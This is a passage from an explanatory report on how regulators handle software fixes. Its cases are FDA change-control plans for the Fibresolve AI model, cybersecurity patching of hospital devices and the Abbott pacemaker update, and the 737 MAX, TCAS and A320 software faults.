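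Imvaria had set two requirements for version 2 in advance. It needed a sensitivity above 30% and a *specificity* (the share of patients without IPF that it left unflagged) above 80%. It also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning that neither measure could be more than 10 percentage points lower after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

Both versions then analysed the same 300 patients, who came from the study that had supported the original authorisation. Converting the reported percentages into patients gives these results:

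| Patients | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All scans: IPF detected, of 83 | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| All scans: others correctly unflagged, of 217 | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |
| Thin-slice scans: IPF detected, of 40 | 22 (55.0%) | 23 (57.5%) |
| Thin-slice scans: others correctly unflagged, of 97 | 80 (82.5%) | 82 (84.5%) |

Doctors are supposed to use Fibresolve on thin-slice scans. Across all 300 patients, version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 points higher than version 1's, with a plausible range from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so version 2 comfortably passed the non-inferiority test. But there is little evidence that it is better. The versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine.

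The update also left the product's clearest weakness in place. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases. Fibresolve shows that a maker can change a model substantially under a change plan, but this update was meant to improve the model generally, not to fix a particular known flaw.

### Why few devices have plans

In *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) searched FDA's databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 they found, 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). FDA authorised the first of these in the third quarter of 2023.

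Timing explains some of the shortfall, because FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024, after many of these makers had filed. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review with data to April 2026, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. Uptake may keep growing, especially as FDA has refused a petition to exempt computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review.

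A plan also costs money before it brings any benefit. The maker has to design tests for changes it may never make, and defend them during the review of a product it wants to start selling. *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that if problems with a plan remain unresolved, FDA may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. A company short of cash could reasonably leave the plan out from the start.

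Plans also exclude many of the changes that bring in new customers, such as new prediction tasks, which were the most common kind of update in Wu and colleagues' count. A maker with no data or budget for retraining gains little from permission to retrain. Dabek and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. Eglovitch quotes their conclusion that "unidentified barriers" remain, although makers with differing levels of experience had obtained plans.

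The study also examined what the public can learn about each plan. It looked for four elements:

| Element | Plans reporting it publicly |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

FDA sees the whole plan, so the version it approved may include elements missing from the public documents. For devices with a notification plan, manufacturers would announce updates through the labelling or instructions in 70% of cases, through the software's interface in 33% and by contacting users directly in 30%. Many plans combine methods, but a clinician could easily miss an update that appeared only in revised instructions.

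These figures count authorised plans, not updates. Makers file no new FDA submission for an update that follows its plan, so the agency's databases cannot show whether they have used their plans. The count also leaves out plans that makers proposed and then withdrew. To find out whether plans reduce freezing, researchers would have to compare how long known flaws stay unfixed in devices with and without plans. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because makers that ask for a plan probably already intend to update more often.

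### Flaws that nobody foresaw

Planned changes can repair flaws the maker did not foresee, because a plan lists changes rather than flaws, and one change can fix many different problems. Suppose hospitals discover that a common heart drug makes the intensive-care program sound false alarms. The maker can collect data on patients who take the drug, retrain the model and release the result under the plan. Likewise, a plan that allows new scanners of the same type can cover a fix for a model that fails on one of them. Some unexpected flaws may still need changes that the maker did not think to include.

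The ventilator example shows the kind of repair that a pre-approved plan does not cover. The maker had planned to retrain its model, but it had to use a different *reference standard*, the method of deciding the right answer for each case. That departed from the protocol, so the maker had to file a new submission. A maker would also need a new submission if it learned that the doctors who labelled its images had used an outdated definition of the disease. Retraining on corrected labels might be the obvious repair, but the plan would not permit it because its pass marks were based on the old definition.

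For such a flaw, the maker faces the same requirements as it would without a plan, plus some extra paperwork. FDA authorises a plan together with a specific version of the device, so a maker that submits a significantly changed device must resubmit the plan to keep it. FDA does not intend to re-examine changes already made under the old plan. A maker that only needs to amend the plan may be able to use the shorter Special 510(k).

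Makers could write broader plans to cover more surprises. FDA discourages this, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not blanket permission to replace a model. But Fibresolve's plan covers the model's design and inputs, which suggests that FDA will accept a fairly broad plan if the tests are fixed.

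Plans probably help most when a model is inaccurate for particular groups of patients or on particular machines. Diagnostic and measurement errors are the most common problems in the recall record, and some of them may be of this kind. Fixes for ordinary coding mistakes often don't need a submission, so they don't need a plan either.

### Changes without outside review

Under a pre-approved change plan, the maker tests the update and judges the results, and nobody outside the company has to review them before the update reaches patients. A careless or over-optimistic maker could release a model worse than the one it replaces.

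Fibresolve's first review shows that an outside reviewer can find weaknesses in a company's own testing. The company had compared the software's sensitivity with that of five experts applying a strict definition of IPF, and its specificity with a fixed 80%. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* objected that this pairing favoured the software on both measures, and found only "a small probable benefit". The agency also warned that the test scans, which dated from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment, and it ordered a post-market study on newer images.

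The tests of version 2 used those same old scans, so they could not answer FDA's question about modern equipment. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include Imvaria's chief executive, acknowledge that reusing the patients means the study is not an independent validation. None of these patients were in the training data, but the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and developers who repeatedly use one test set can gradually come to favor models that happen to suit it. FDA asks makers how they will prevent this.

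The sensitivity test was stricter than its 30% pass mark suggests. To show a sensitivity above 30% at the usual 5% significance level, version 2 had to detect at least 33 of the 83 patients with IPF, only one fewer than version 1 detected. A 10-point fall in sensitivity would have meant missing eight more patients, enough to fail the test. The specificity test was weaker for the product's approved use. Version 2 cleared 80% across all the scans, but these included thick-slice scans, which fall outside that use. On thin-slice scans alone, the plausible range for its specificity extends down to 76%.

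Several rules limit the damage a bad update could do. Comparing each update with the original device prevents gradual decline, at least on whatever the maker tests. Rival makers must compare their products with the version FDA cleared, so an unreviewed change does not become the standard for other devices. Makers are also supposed to monitor their products after each release, but the review of radiology plans found no continuous performance monitoring or set thresholds for retraining in the public summaries. The review argues that FDA should authorise a plan only if the maker reports such controls in a standard form.

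The risk from Fibresolve's update looks small, since it changed ten of 300 results, mostly for the better. But a less careful maker could produce equally reassuring figures from an old test set. Publishing the results of every release and including some new patients in every test would make that harder without bringing back the wait for FDA review. But adding new patients would raise the cost of each release. Fibresolve's reference diagnoses used surgical tissue from 95% of the 300 patients, and that tissue took years to collect.

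## Security patches for hospital equipment

Hospital equipment that connects to a network can have the same kinds of security flaws as other computers. The FDA usually lets manufacturers fix these flaws without a submission or a pre-approved plan, although some people in the industry have believed otherwise. If equipment stays unpatched when the FDA requires no review, the reason must be something other than an approval requirement.

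### What FDA requires

FDA's general test for software changes already exempts most changes that only strengthen security. Under FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the maker estimates how easily an attacker could exploit a flaw and how badly that could hurt a patient, and must then classify the risk as "controlled", meaning acceptably low, or "uncontrolled". One of FDA's examples of a controlled risk is a laboratory analyser whose database would let an intruder read patient records but not alter them. The guidance does not count loss of privacy as patient harm. An example of an uncontrolled risk is an implanted heart device that a stranger could reprogram because its password is fixed in the software.

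| Security change | What FDA asks for |
|---|---|
| Patch for a controlled risk | Typically no review before release and no separate report |
| Patch for an uncontrolled risk | A report, unless the maker meets FDA's deadlines; the maker also checks whether it needs a submission |
| New login or encryption method, new kind of connection, different operating system | Possibly a new submission |

A maker can avoid reporting an uncontrolled risk only if it warns customers within 30 days, distributes a tested fix within 60, and belongs to a group that shares information about threats. The flaw must also have caused no known deaths or serious injuries. Patching quickly therefore reduces a maker's paperwork.

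In a fact sheet, FDA lists as a myth the belief that manufacturers cannot update medical devices for cybersecurity. FDA says they always can, and that it "does not typically need to review" changes made solely for security. MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication, describes the myth more fully, as the belief that manufacturers cannot update a device without returning to FDA for "re-certification". Indiana University warns on its security pages about a similar belief, that patching FDA-regulated systems involves onerous changes and FDA paperwork. These corrections suggest that the belief was common, but they don't show how many patches it delayed.

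The 2016 policy allowed makers to patch but gave them no new duty to do so. Congress created one in December 2022 with section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (*Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*). It covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Their makers must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws and a list of the device's software components. They must also provide patches for known unacceptable flaws on a "reasonably justified regular cycle", and for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. The model of release intervals also supports combining a regular schedule with faster patches for severe flaws.

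FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the law so broadly that even a USB port can count as an ability to connect to the internet. But the law applies only to devices submitted to FDA since 29 March 2023. According to FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, an older device comes under the law only when its maker files for a change that needs review. This gives makers of old equipment an extra reason to avoid such changes. The law also requires makers only to offer patches. According to Healthcare IT News' *It's time FDA and CISA update their medical device agreement, says GAO*, FDA does not regulate how hospitals use or maintain their equipment.

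### How much equipment is vulnerable

According to the most widely quoted figure, 53% of internet-connected hospital equipment, medical and non-medical, had known critical vulnerabilities in January 2022. *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cites the figure from an FBI notice. The figure does not separate devices whose makers had never issued a patch from those whose hospitals had not installed one.

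Bracciale, Loreti and Bianchi (2023), in *Cybersecurity vulnerability analysis of medical devices purchased by national health services*, instead searched records of 92 million purchases by public bodies in 36 countries for medical devices named in US government security alerts. They found 14,478 matching purchases, covering 202 types of device and 1,241 health facilities. About 20% of the vulnerabilities they matched were critical, roughly twice the share among software vulnerabilities in general.

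These records show what hospitals bought but not whether anyone later patched it. Some purchases were of spare parts or supplies, which only imply that the hospital owned the device. Italy and Romania account for three-quarters of the matches, largely because they publish detailed records. Bracciale and colleagues also report that an average of 3.2 years passed between a device's purchase and the announcement of its flaw. That period doesn't measure patching delays, because it ends when the flaw becomes public.

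Figures for ordinary hospital computers are worse, though not directly comparable. *Hospital cybersecurity risks and gaps*, a review for non-specialists, reports that 71–80% of hospitals' Windows computers ran unsupported versions in 2019–20. Together, these sources make it likely that vulnerable equipment is common, but none shows how long hospitals leave an available patch uninstalled.

The harm from these flaws so far appears small. GAO cites a 2023 finding by the Department of Health and Human Services that medical devices were not among the most common ways into hospital networks. FDA lists more than a dozen alerts since 2013 on its *Cybersecurity* page and says it knows of no patient injuries or deaths connected to them. But past harm is a poor guide to future harm if attackers change their targets, and one infected device can spread an attack to the rest of a hospital's network.

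### What still stands between a patch and a device

The maker has to test every patch, whether or not FDA reviews it. Suppose Microsoft fixes a flaw in the version of Windows inside an infusion pump. According to Bracciale and colleagues, the pump's maker studies how the patch affects its product, then verifies and certifies the result. The hospital then tests the patched pump in its own setting and considers the effects on patients and staff schedules before the patch can be installed on every pump. FDA's rules make the pump's maker responsible for the first round of testing even though it did not write Windows. When a widely used component has a flaw, many companies therefore have to revalidate their products separately, as happened in December 2021 when FDA asked makers to check their products for the Log4j flaw.

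A hospital could try to install Microsoft's patch itself. FDA accepts in its fact sheet that hospitals may need to do this and advises them to work closely with the maker. But a warranty or service contract may forbid changes the maker has not approved, and FDA's permission does not override a contract. A hospital that patches anyway could have to pay for the next repair and would take responsibility for a machine it did not design. Hospitals told GAO that some vendors also charge extra for protections such as encryption or antivirus software.

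Installing a patch takes equipment out of use. Hospitals resisted this even for the ordinary servers that Dissanayake and colleagues studied. Patching also requires staff and money, which are scarce. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion*, a paper on the heart-lung machines used in surgery, puts hospitals' typical profit margins at 1–3% and describes their security departments as chronically understaffed.

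Some equipment has no patch available. A scanner can outlast the operating system inside it by many years, and *Cybersecurity considerations for radiology departments involved with artificial intelligence* warns that a flaw found after support ends can become a permanent risk. *Leveraging MDS2 and SBOM data for LLM-assisted vulnerability analysis of medical devices* examined manufacturers' software inventories and found that some still listed Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Sometimes a software patch is not enough. When Fresenius Kabi fixed flaws in its infusion system in 2021, about 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes.

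Hospitals can protect such devices by disconnecting them from the network, and FDA accepts this as a way to control the risk. But the flaw remains, and the hospital may lose a useful function. For example, Bracciale and colleagues mention a syringe pump that updates its drug library wirelessly. If these pumps were disconnected, staff would have to update each one by hand.

### The pacemaker update of 2017

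In 2016 the security company MedSec and the investment firm Muddy Waters publicised flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. They had bet that St. Jude's shares would fall, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. Abbott bought St. Jude in January 2017 and inherited the problem. Doctors adjust St. Jude's pacemakers by radio, and the flaws could let an intruder do the same. AARP (2017), an organisation for older Americans, reported that an intruder could alter a pacemaker's programmed commands or rapidly drain its battery.

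FDA classed the patch as a recall to reduce the risk of patient harm, and approved the new firmware (the software built into the pacemaker) on 23 August 2017, according to CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. The flaws had been public since the previous year, but the dates do not show how much of that time Abbott spent writing and testing the fix and how much FDA spent reviewing it. After the approval, Abbott recalled about 465,000 pacemakers of six models, as Mezher (2017) reported in *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch*. Patients did not need to have their pacemakers removed, because a clinic could update them in about three minutes.

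The update was also risky, because replacing a pacemaker's firmware can fail and, at worst, disable the device. If this happened once in 10,000 updates, a rate invented for illustration, updating all 465,000 pacemakers would disable about 46 of them.

According to the American Hospital Association (2017), FDA advised doctors to discuss the risks and benefits of the pacemaker update with each patient at the next regular visit and decide whether it suited that patient. FDA and Abbott advised against replacing pacemakers as a precaution. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study in which 25% of patients received the update at their next clinic visit, with no pacing failures. The other 75% may include patients who were never offered the update or who received it later, as well as patients who refused it.

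Declining the update could be reasonable for some patients, such as someone whose heart cannot keep an adequate rhythm without the pacemaker. In the example, the update carries a one in 10,000 chance that the pacemaker stops working while the patient is in the clinic. Keeping the old firmware carries the chance that someone will attack this particular patient's pacemaker during the rest of the device's life. FDA knew of no such attack on anyone. Leaving the pacemaker alone would be safer unless the doctor thought a life-threatening attack was likelier than one in 10,000. The case for updating would be stronger if the clinic had emergency pacing equipment at hand, which would make a failure less dangerous, or if the patient was more likely than most to be targeted.

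The study's clean record would not have ruled out rare failures. If one update in 10,000 disables a pacemaker, there is still about a three-in-four chance that no such failure would occur in a study of 3,000 patients. A cautious doctor would therefore have learned only a little by waiting for others to go first, as Beattie and colleagues recommended for ordinary patches.

The best argument for updating early is that attackers might not give much warning. A server administrator who has postponed a patch can install it within hours of the first attack, but hundreds of thousands of pacemaker patients would each need a clinic appointment. Doctors who judged each patient separately had little reason to consider the wait for appointments. The FDA could have given that wait more weight by recommending the update for everyone, but this could have disabled some pacemakers to prevent an attack that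 might never come.

Abbott's next update, for its implanted defibrillators, gave doctors a stronger reason to act because it also protected patients from a battery fault that had already appeared in some devices. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*, a review of FDA's alerts, describes the new firmware, which FDA announced in April 2018. It fixed security flaws and made the defibrillator vibrate if its battery began to drain abnormally fast, a fault that could stop the device from delivering a life-saving shock.

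### Where approval still causes delay

Most routine patches never go through FDA review, so the review explains little of the backlog, and testing by manufacturers explains more. FDA's quality rules require this testing, but a careful manufacturer would do most of it anyway, because a bad patch could stop a pump or a ventilator. If people delay a patch because they wrongly believe FDA must approve it, the remedy is to correct that belief, not to loosen the rule.

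Approval matters more for deeper repairs. Bracciale and colleagues found that the most common weakness in their data, accounting for 9% of cases, was a password or other credential built into the software. Replacing it may mean redesigning how users log in, and FDA lists changes to authentication methods among those that may need a submission. Moving a scanner from Windows XP to a supported system may also need a submission, which would bring an old device under section 524B for the first time. The maker would then have to give FDA a security plan and a component list for a product it may no longer sell. FDA probably isn't responsible for most of the delay, though, because the maker would also have to adapt and retest its software on the new system, perhaps for hardware too old to run it, and the hospital might be planning to replace the scanner anyway.

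## Airliner software: three faults and how long each took to fix

Manufacturers of hospital equipment can release most security patches without waiting for the FDA. Aircraft manufacturers have less freedom, because an airliner's software is part of its approved design and even a small correction needs some form of approval. Three airliner faults show how widely the time to fix a flaw can vary. Airbus and the regulators dealt with one within about a month of the incident that exposed it. Another was still in service more than a decade after researchers predicted it.

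### How DO-178C governs a change

Aviation regulators approve software only as part of an aircraft or a piece of equipment. Most developers seek approval by following *DO-178C*, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published in 2011. The standard isn't law, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept it as a way to meet their rules.

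The developer first works out the worst thing a failure of the software could do. The answer sets one of five levels, and the higher levels demand more evidence:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as losing the aircraft | Every condition, shown to matter by itself | 71 |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | Every decision, with each possible outcome | 69 |
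| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every statement in the code | 62 |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing | 0 |

Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and reviewers must be able to follow those links in both directions. Developers also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program shows a warning if two sensors disagree *and* a dial is on. One test with both conditions true runs every statement, which is enough at level C. Level B needs a second test in which the warning stays off, such as one where the sensors agree. Only level A requires a test with disagreeing sensors and the dial off. Even that test will pass if the requirement wrongly says the warning should stay off in that case.

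When a developer changes something, they use the links to find which requirements, code and tests the change affects. The impact analysis must also cover indirect effects, such as new code that runs too slowly or takes memory another function needs. The results determine what to retest and help determine whether the change is "major" or "minor". American rules define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on characteristics such as strength, reliability or airworthiness. Company employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf do much of the approval work.

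Much of this effort is the same for one correction as for twenty, so developers log flaws in *problem reports* and save the fixes for a planned release, much as in the release-interval model. Regulators will approve software with known problems still open, provided the developer has assessed each one and justified leaving it.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the cost of a small change. In 2017 Robert Hickey, an aviation security manager at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that changing one line of avionics code costs $1 million and takes a year. He gave a round number without a breakdown while arguing that patching aircraft is too expensive, so the figure is at best a rough guide to the cost.

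### The 737 MAX alert

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose lift. The Boeing 737 MAX measures this angle with a sensor on each side, and the message "AOA DISAGREE" should appear if the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This alert was standard equipment, but a dial showing the angle itself was optional, and fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the first crash had one.

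*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the fault to a fix for a different problem. In early 2015 the alert worked without the dial, as Boeing had asked. Boeing then noticed that the alert could appear when one sensor was sending no valid data, which made the comparison meaningless. In July the supplier, Rockwell Collins, changed the software to check that the dial was on display before showing the alert. Boeing retested the original problem, found it solved and accepted the fix. Nobody noticed that the alert now worked only on aircraft with the optional dial, because the retest was too narrow to catch it.

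The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, and airlines began flying it two months later. The committee's records give these dates for what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | Boeing discovers the fault during tests |
| September 2017 | A Boeing certification document records the decision to defer the fix to 2020 |
| 7 November 2017 | Boeing confirms the deferral at a meeting with its supplier |
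| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people; Boeing tells the FAA about the alert afterwards |
| 14 November 2018 | Boeing sends the supplier revised requirements |
| 25 February 2019 | The FAA certifies the corrected software |
| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds the MAX after a second crash |

Boeing explained the deferral in a May 2019 statement, reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*. Company specialists had reviewed the missing alert and decided that it did not affect safety, and that the software was acceptable until "the next planned display system software update". That update was due in 2020, when Boeing expected the larger MAX 10 to enter service. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the delay, but the company did not tell the agency itself for 13 months, according to Engineering News' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert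 issue to FAA*, or for more than 14 months by the committee's dates.

Airlines did not know either. Boeing drafted a notice to them but never sent it. In August 2018, a year after finding the fault, it gave Lion Air a flight manual that still described a working alert. By the time of the crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work.

### Did certification cost delay the alert?

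Boeing said it waited because the fault was harmless and an update was already on the way. Recertification cost does not appear as a reason in Boeing's statement or in the committee's account of the alert. But a company that could release software instantly and for free would have no reason to wait for a planned update, so the time and expense of a release probably mattered, and approval was part of that.

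Once Boeing decided to hurry, the work took 103 days from revised requirements to FAA certification. If it had moved that fast in August 2017, the alert would have been working by the end of the year, before Boeing delivered most of the affected aircraft. A fix made after a fatal crash gets more staff and attention than an ordinary one, so 103 days may be close to the minimum. Even so, Boeing had planned to take nearly three years, and most of that time was spent waiting for the next release.

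Boeing employees did write about the burden of certification for another system, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS moved a control surface on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *DeFazio, Larsen and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA* quotes minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting in which employees warned that if the company presented MCAS as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing function.

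Training costs also affected the design. Boeing had promised to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous 737. The committee found that the goal of avoiding simulator training restricted some safety features, including a backup airspeed display. This is better evidence that approval can discourage improvements, but it concerns design choices made before anyone was flying the aircraft.

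Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on both fatal flights. Repairing the alert might have exposed the bad sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, though it would not have changed MCAS. Mechanics installed that sensor the day before the crash, and its readings were off by 21 degrees. On the first flight with the new sensor, the crew struggled with the controls and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot. A working alert would have shown them that the two sensors disagreed. Indonesian investigators concluded that, without the alert, the crew lacked valid information, which contributed to a significant loss of awareness of the situation.

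But that crew had other warnings, including conflicting airspeed readings and a control column that shook throughout the flight. The captain reported a problem to an engineer but did not mention the shaking. The alert would have pointed more directly to the faulty part, though nobody can know whether the engineers would have replaced it overnight.

In February 2019, the FAA agreed with Boeing that the missing alert was not an unsafe condition. Five months later, the FAA's acting head told the committee that the alert still had to work, because every feature in a certified design is mandatory on each aircraft built to it. Because Boeing had not fixed the software, it had been delivering aircraft that did not match their approved design. As of November 2021, committee leaders knew of no penalty for this. Boeing needed FAA certification for the fix, even though it would make the aircraft match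 a design the agency had already approved. The FDA would probably have let a device maker restore a device to its cleared specification by documenting the change internally.

### Collision warnings that failed to reverse

The second fault was much more dangerous. TCAS II, the *Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System*, tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. When both aircraft carry it, the two units coordinate by radio so one crew climbs and the other descends. If one crew does the opposite of what its unit advises, the other unit may need to reverse its advice.

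Version 7.0, which Europe introduced in 2000, could make such a reversal, but not while the two aircraft were climbing or descending at nearly the same height. Two aircraft could therefore keep descending towards each other. *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports that EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, predicted the problem from simulations in 2000. The fault contributed to a near-collision over Japan in 2001.

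On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. As they began to do so, their TCAS collision-avoidance unit issued a command to climb, while the Boeing's unit issued a command to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard. Reversing the Boeing's command from descend to climb could have separated them.

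Version 7.0 also had a badly worded instruction. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the reverse. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) reports that this second fault was identified in 2003. The wording had replaced the previous version's "reduce climb", which pilots had sometimes heard as "climb". Version 7.1 changed the instruction to "Level off, level off" and added checks on whether each aircraft was following its advice.

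Chabert and Drévillon estimated that the two faults together created a collision risk of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one collision every three years in European airspace. That was more than 25 times the tolerable rate for catastrophic equipment failures. They expected one collision every 12 years if every aircraft had version 7.1.

The estimate may have been somewhat high. It implies about three collisions between Überlingen and March 2012, when Europe began requiring version 7.1 on new aircraft. No airliners collided over Europe in that period, and if the estimate were right, there was only about a one in 25 chance of that. But Chabert and Drévillon counted eight other European incidents in five years where the reversal fault appeared and only chance prevented a collision.

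### Eight years to a standard and seven more to install it

RTCA approved the standard for version 7.1 in June 2008 and EUROCAE followed in September, according to *TCAS II version 7.1* (2022) on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary. No manufacturer could have changed the logic alone, because units from different makers have to coordinate in flight. The eight years between the prediction and the standard included monitoring real flights, designing the changes, testing them in simulation and reaching agreement between the US and Europe. No public breakdown shows how much of that time approval took.

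Installing the new version took almost as long. Chabert and Drévillon compared 15 schedules for introducing it and found that fitting it only to new aircraft would bring no benefit in the short term and little later. They described the typical pattern as a "late rush", in which most operators upgrade in the last months before a deadline. Steady upgrading, they found, would reduce risk much more. They recommended acting as fast as possible.

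The industry did not oppose the change. EASA's *Opinion 05/2010* (2010) reports that everyone who commented on the proposed rule accepted its safety benefits, and that a clear majority wanted version 7.1 introduced early. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) nevertheless allowed time for manufacturers to supply the equipment. New aircraft had to carry version 7.1 from March 2012, and older ones by December 2015. The International Civil Aviation Organization set later global dates, January 2014 for new aircraft and January 2017 for older ones, according to *TCAS 7.1 Upgrade*, a page by Duncan Aviation, which sells the upgrade.

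The United States set no such deadline. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Collision avoidance system* still lets large airliners fly with version 7.0, and some with an even older version installed years ago. The FAA encourages airlines to install 7.1 "as soon as practical". Many American aircraft may have 7.1 anyway, since Europe requires it for flights in European airspace.

An airline pays the whole cost of an upgrade but shares the benefit, because a timely reversal saves the people in both aircraft. Without a deadline, each airline has a reason to let others go first. This is a more likely explanation for why older aircraft kept version 7.0 after 2008 than approval of the new logic, which can't explain it. Fitting the upgrade to each type of aircraft also needed approval, but the FAA publishes guidance on getting version 7.1 installations approved.

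### The A320's return to an earlier version

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little height. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* says it was probably a JetBlue flight from Cancun to Newark. Airbus suspected a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. The company found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls depend on, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*.

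The suspect computers ran software version L104. On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, Airbus told airlines to replace it and EASA made the instruction compulsory. Affected aircraft had to return to the previous version, L103+, before their next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. EASA acted on a preliminary assessment in which the computer was only a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement of the elevators could push the aircraft beyond its structural limits.

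The fault affected about 6,000 aircraft worldwide. According to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, technicians could reload the old software on newer aircraft within a few hours, between flights, but some older aircraft needed different hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft at $85 an hour, or $140,250 for about 550 American aircraft. The estimate excludes parts, for which the FAA had no data, and cancelled flights. It also excludes the cost of developing and approving a correction, because the replacement already existed.

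AeroMorning notes that Airbus had intended L104 as an improvement, so airlines that went back to the earlier version lost whatever L104 had added. In July 2026 EASA widened its order to permit later versions as well.

The incident also shows why some operators are wary of updates. The FAA's order applied to 2,007 American aircraft, but nearly three-quarters needed no work because their configuration was not affected. An airline that had been slow to install L104 would have avoided the problem, just as administrators in Beattie and colleagues' study could avoid faulty patches by waiting.

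### Why one repair was so much faster

| | 737 MAX alert | TCAS II version 7.0 | A320 version L104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official view of the danger | Not a safety issue | A collision about every three years in Europe | Structural failure in the worst case |
| Time from discovery to an approved remedy | 18 months | About 8 years, to a new standard | None, as the remedy was already approved |
| Deadline for existing aircraft | None before the MAX was grounded | December 2015 in Europe, none in the US | Before the next passenger flight |
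| Who paid | Probably Boeing | Aircraft operators | Airlines, at least for labour |
| Approved alternative | Only with the optional dial | Only an older version with weaker logic | The previous version |

Severity alone does not explain these differences. The TCAS fault had contributed to a fatal collision, yet it took by far the longest to remove. Airlines could not solve it by reverting to the previous version, because that version could not reverse its advice at all when both aircraft in an encounter had TCAS. Grounding every aircraft with version 7.0 would have stopped most air travel, and switching the system off would have removed a protection that usually worked.

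Airbus had a much easier choice. L103+ was already approved and had a record in service, so a regulator could order airlines to go back to it without waiting for new tests. If it had not existed, EASA would have had to ground about 6,000 aircraft or let them fly with a suspected flaw while Airbus wrote a fix. Keeping the last approved version ready to reload can therefore cut the cost of an urgent repair, but only if a recent update introduced the flaw.

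Boeing may also have had a partial alternative. The alert worked on aircraft with the optional dial, a configuration the FAA had already approved, so Boeing could perhaps have offered the dial free to every customer until the corrected software was ready. It would have had to tell airlines about the fault, and some would have had to brief their pilots on a new display. A simple notice would have been cheaper still and needed no software change, so it is hard to blame certification for the lack of one.

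How quickly each fault was fixed depended less on the direct cost of the work than on who bore the consequences of waiting. An A320 that kept L104 could not carry passengers, so its owner lost money every day. Boeing could keep delivering aircraft with the broken alert. Airlines could keep flying with the old TCAS logic until a firm deadline stopped them in Europe, and regulators set that deadline long after they knew about the risk.

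### Proposals for machine-learning components

DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace a requirement to particular lines of code, which they cannot do with a neural network. Under EASA's guidance on machine learning, updated to a second edition in 2024, developers instead define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the training and test data cover them. The guidance applies only to models that finish learning before approval. In November 2025 EASA began consulting on more detailed provisions for trustworthy AI in aviation.

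The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" systems, which continue to change. Under either agency's approach, a retrained model would be a new version and would have to go through change control. The developer would probably have to repeat most of the tests even for a narrow correction.

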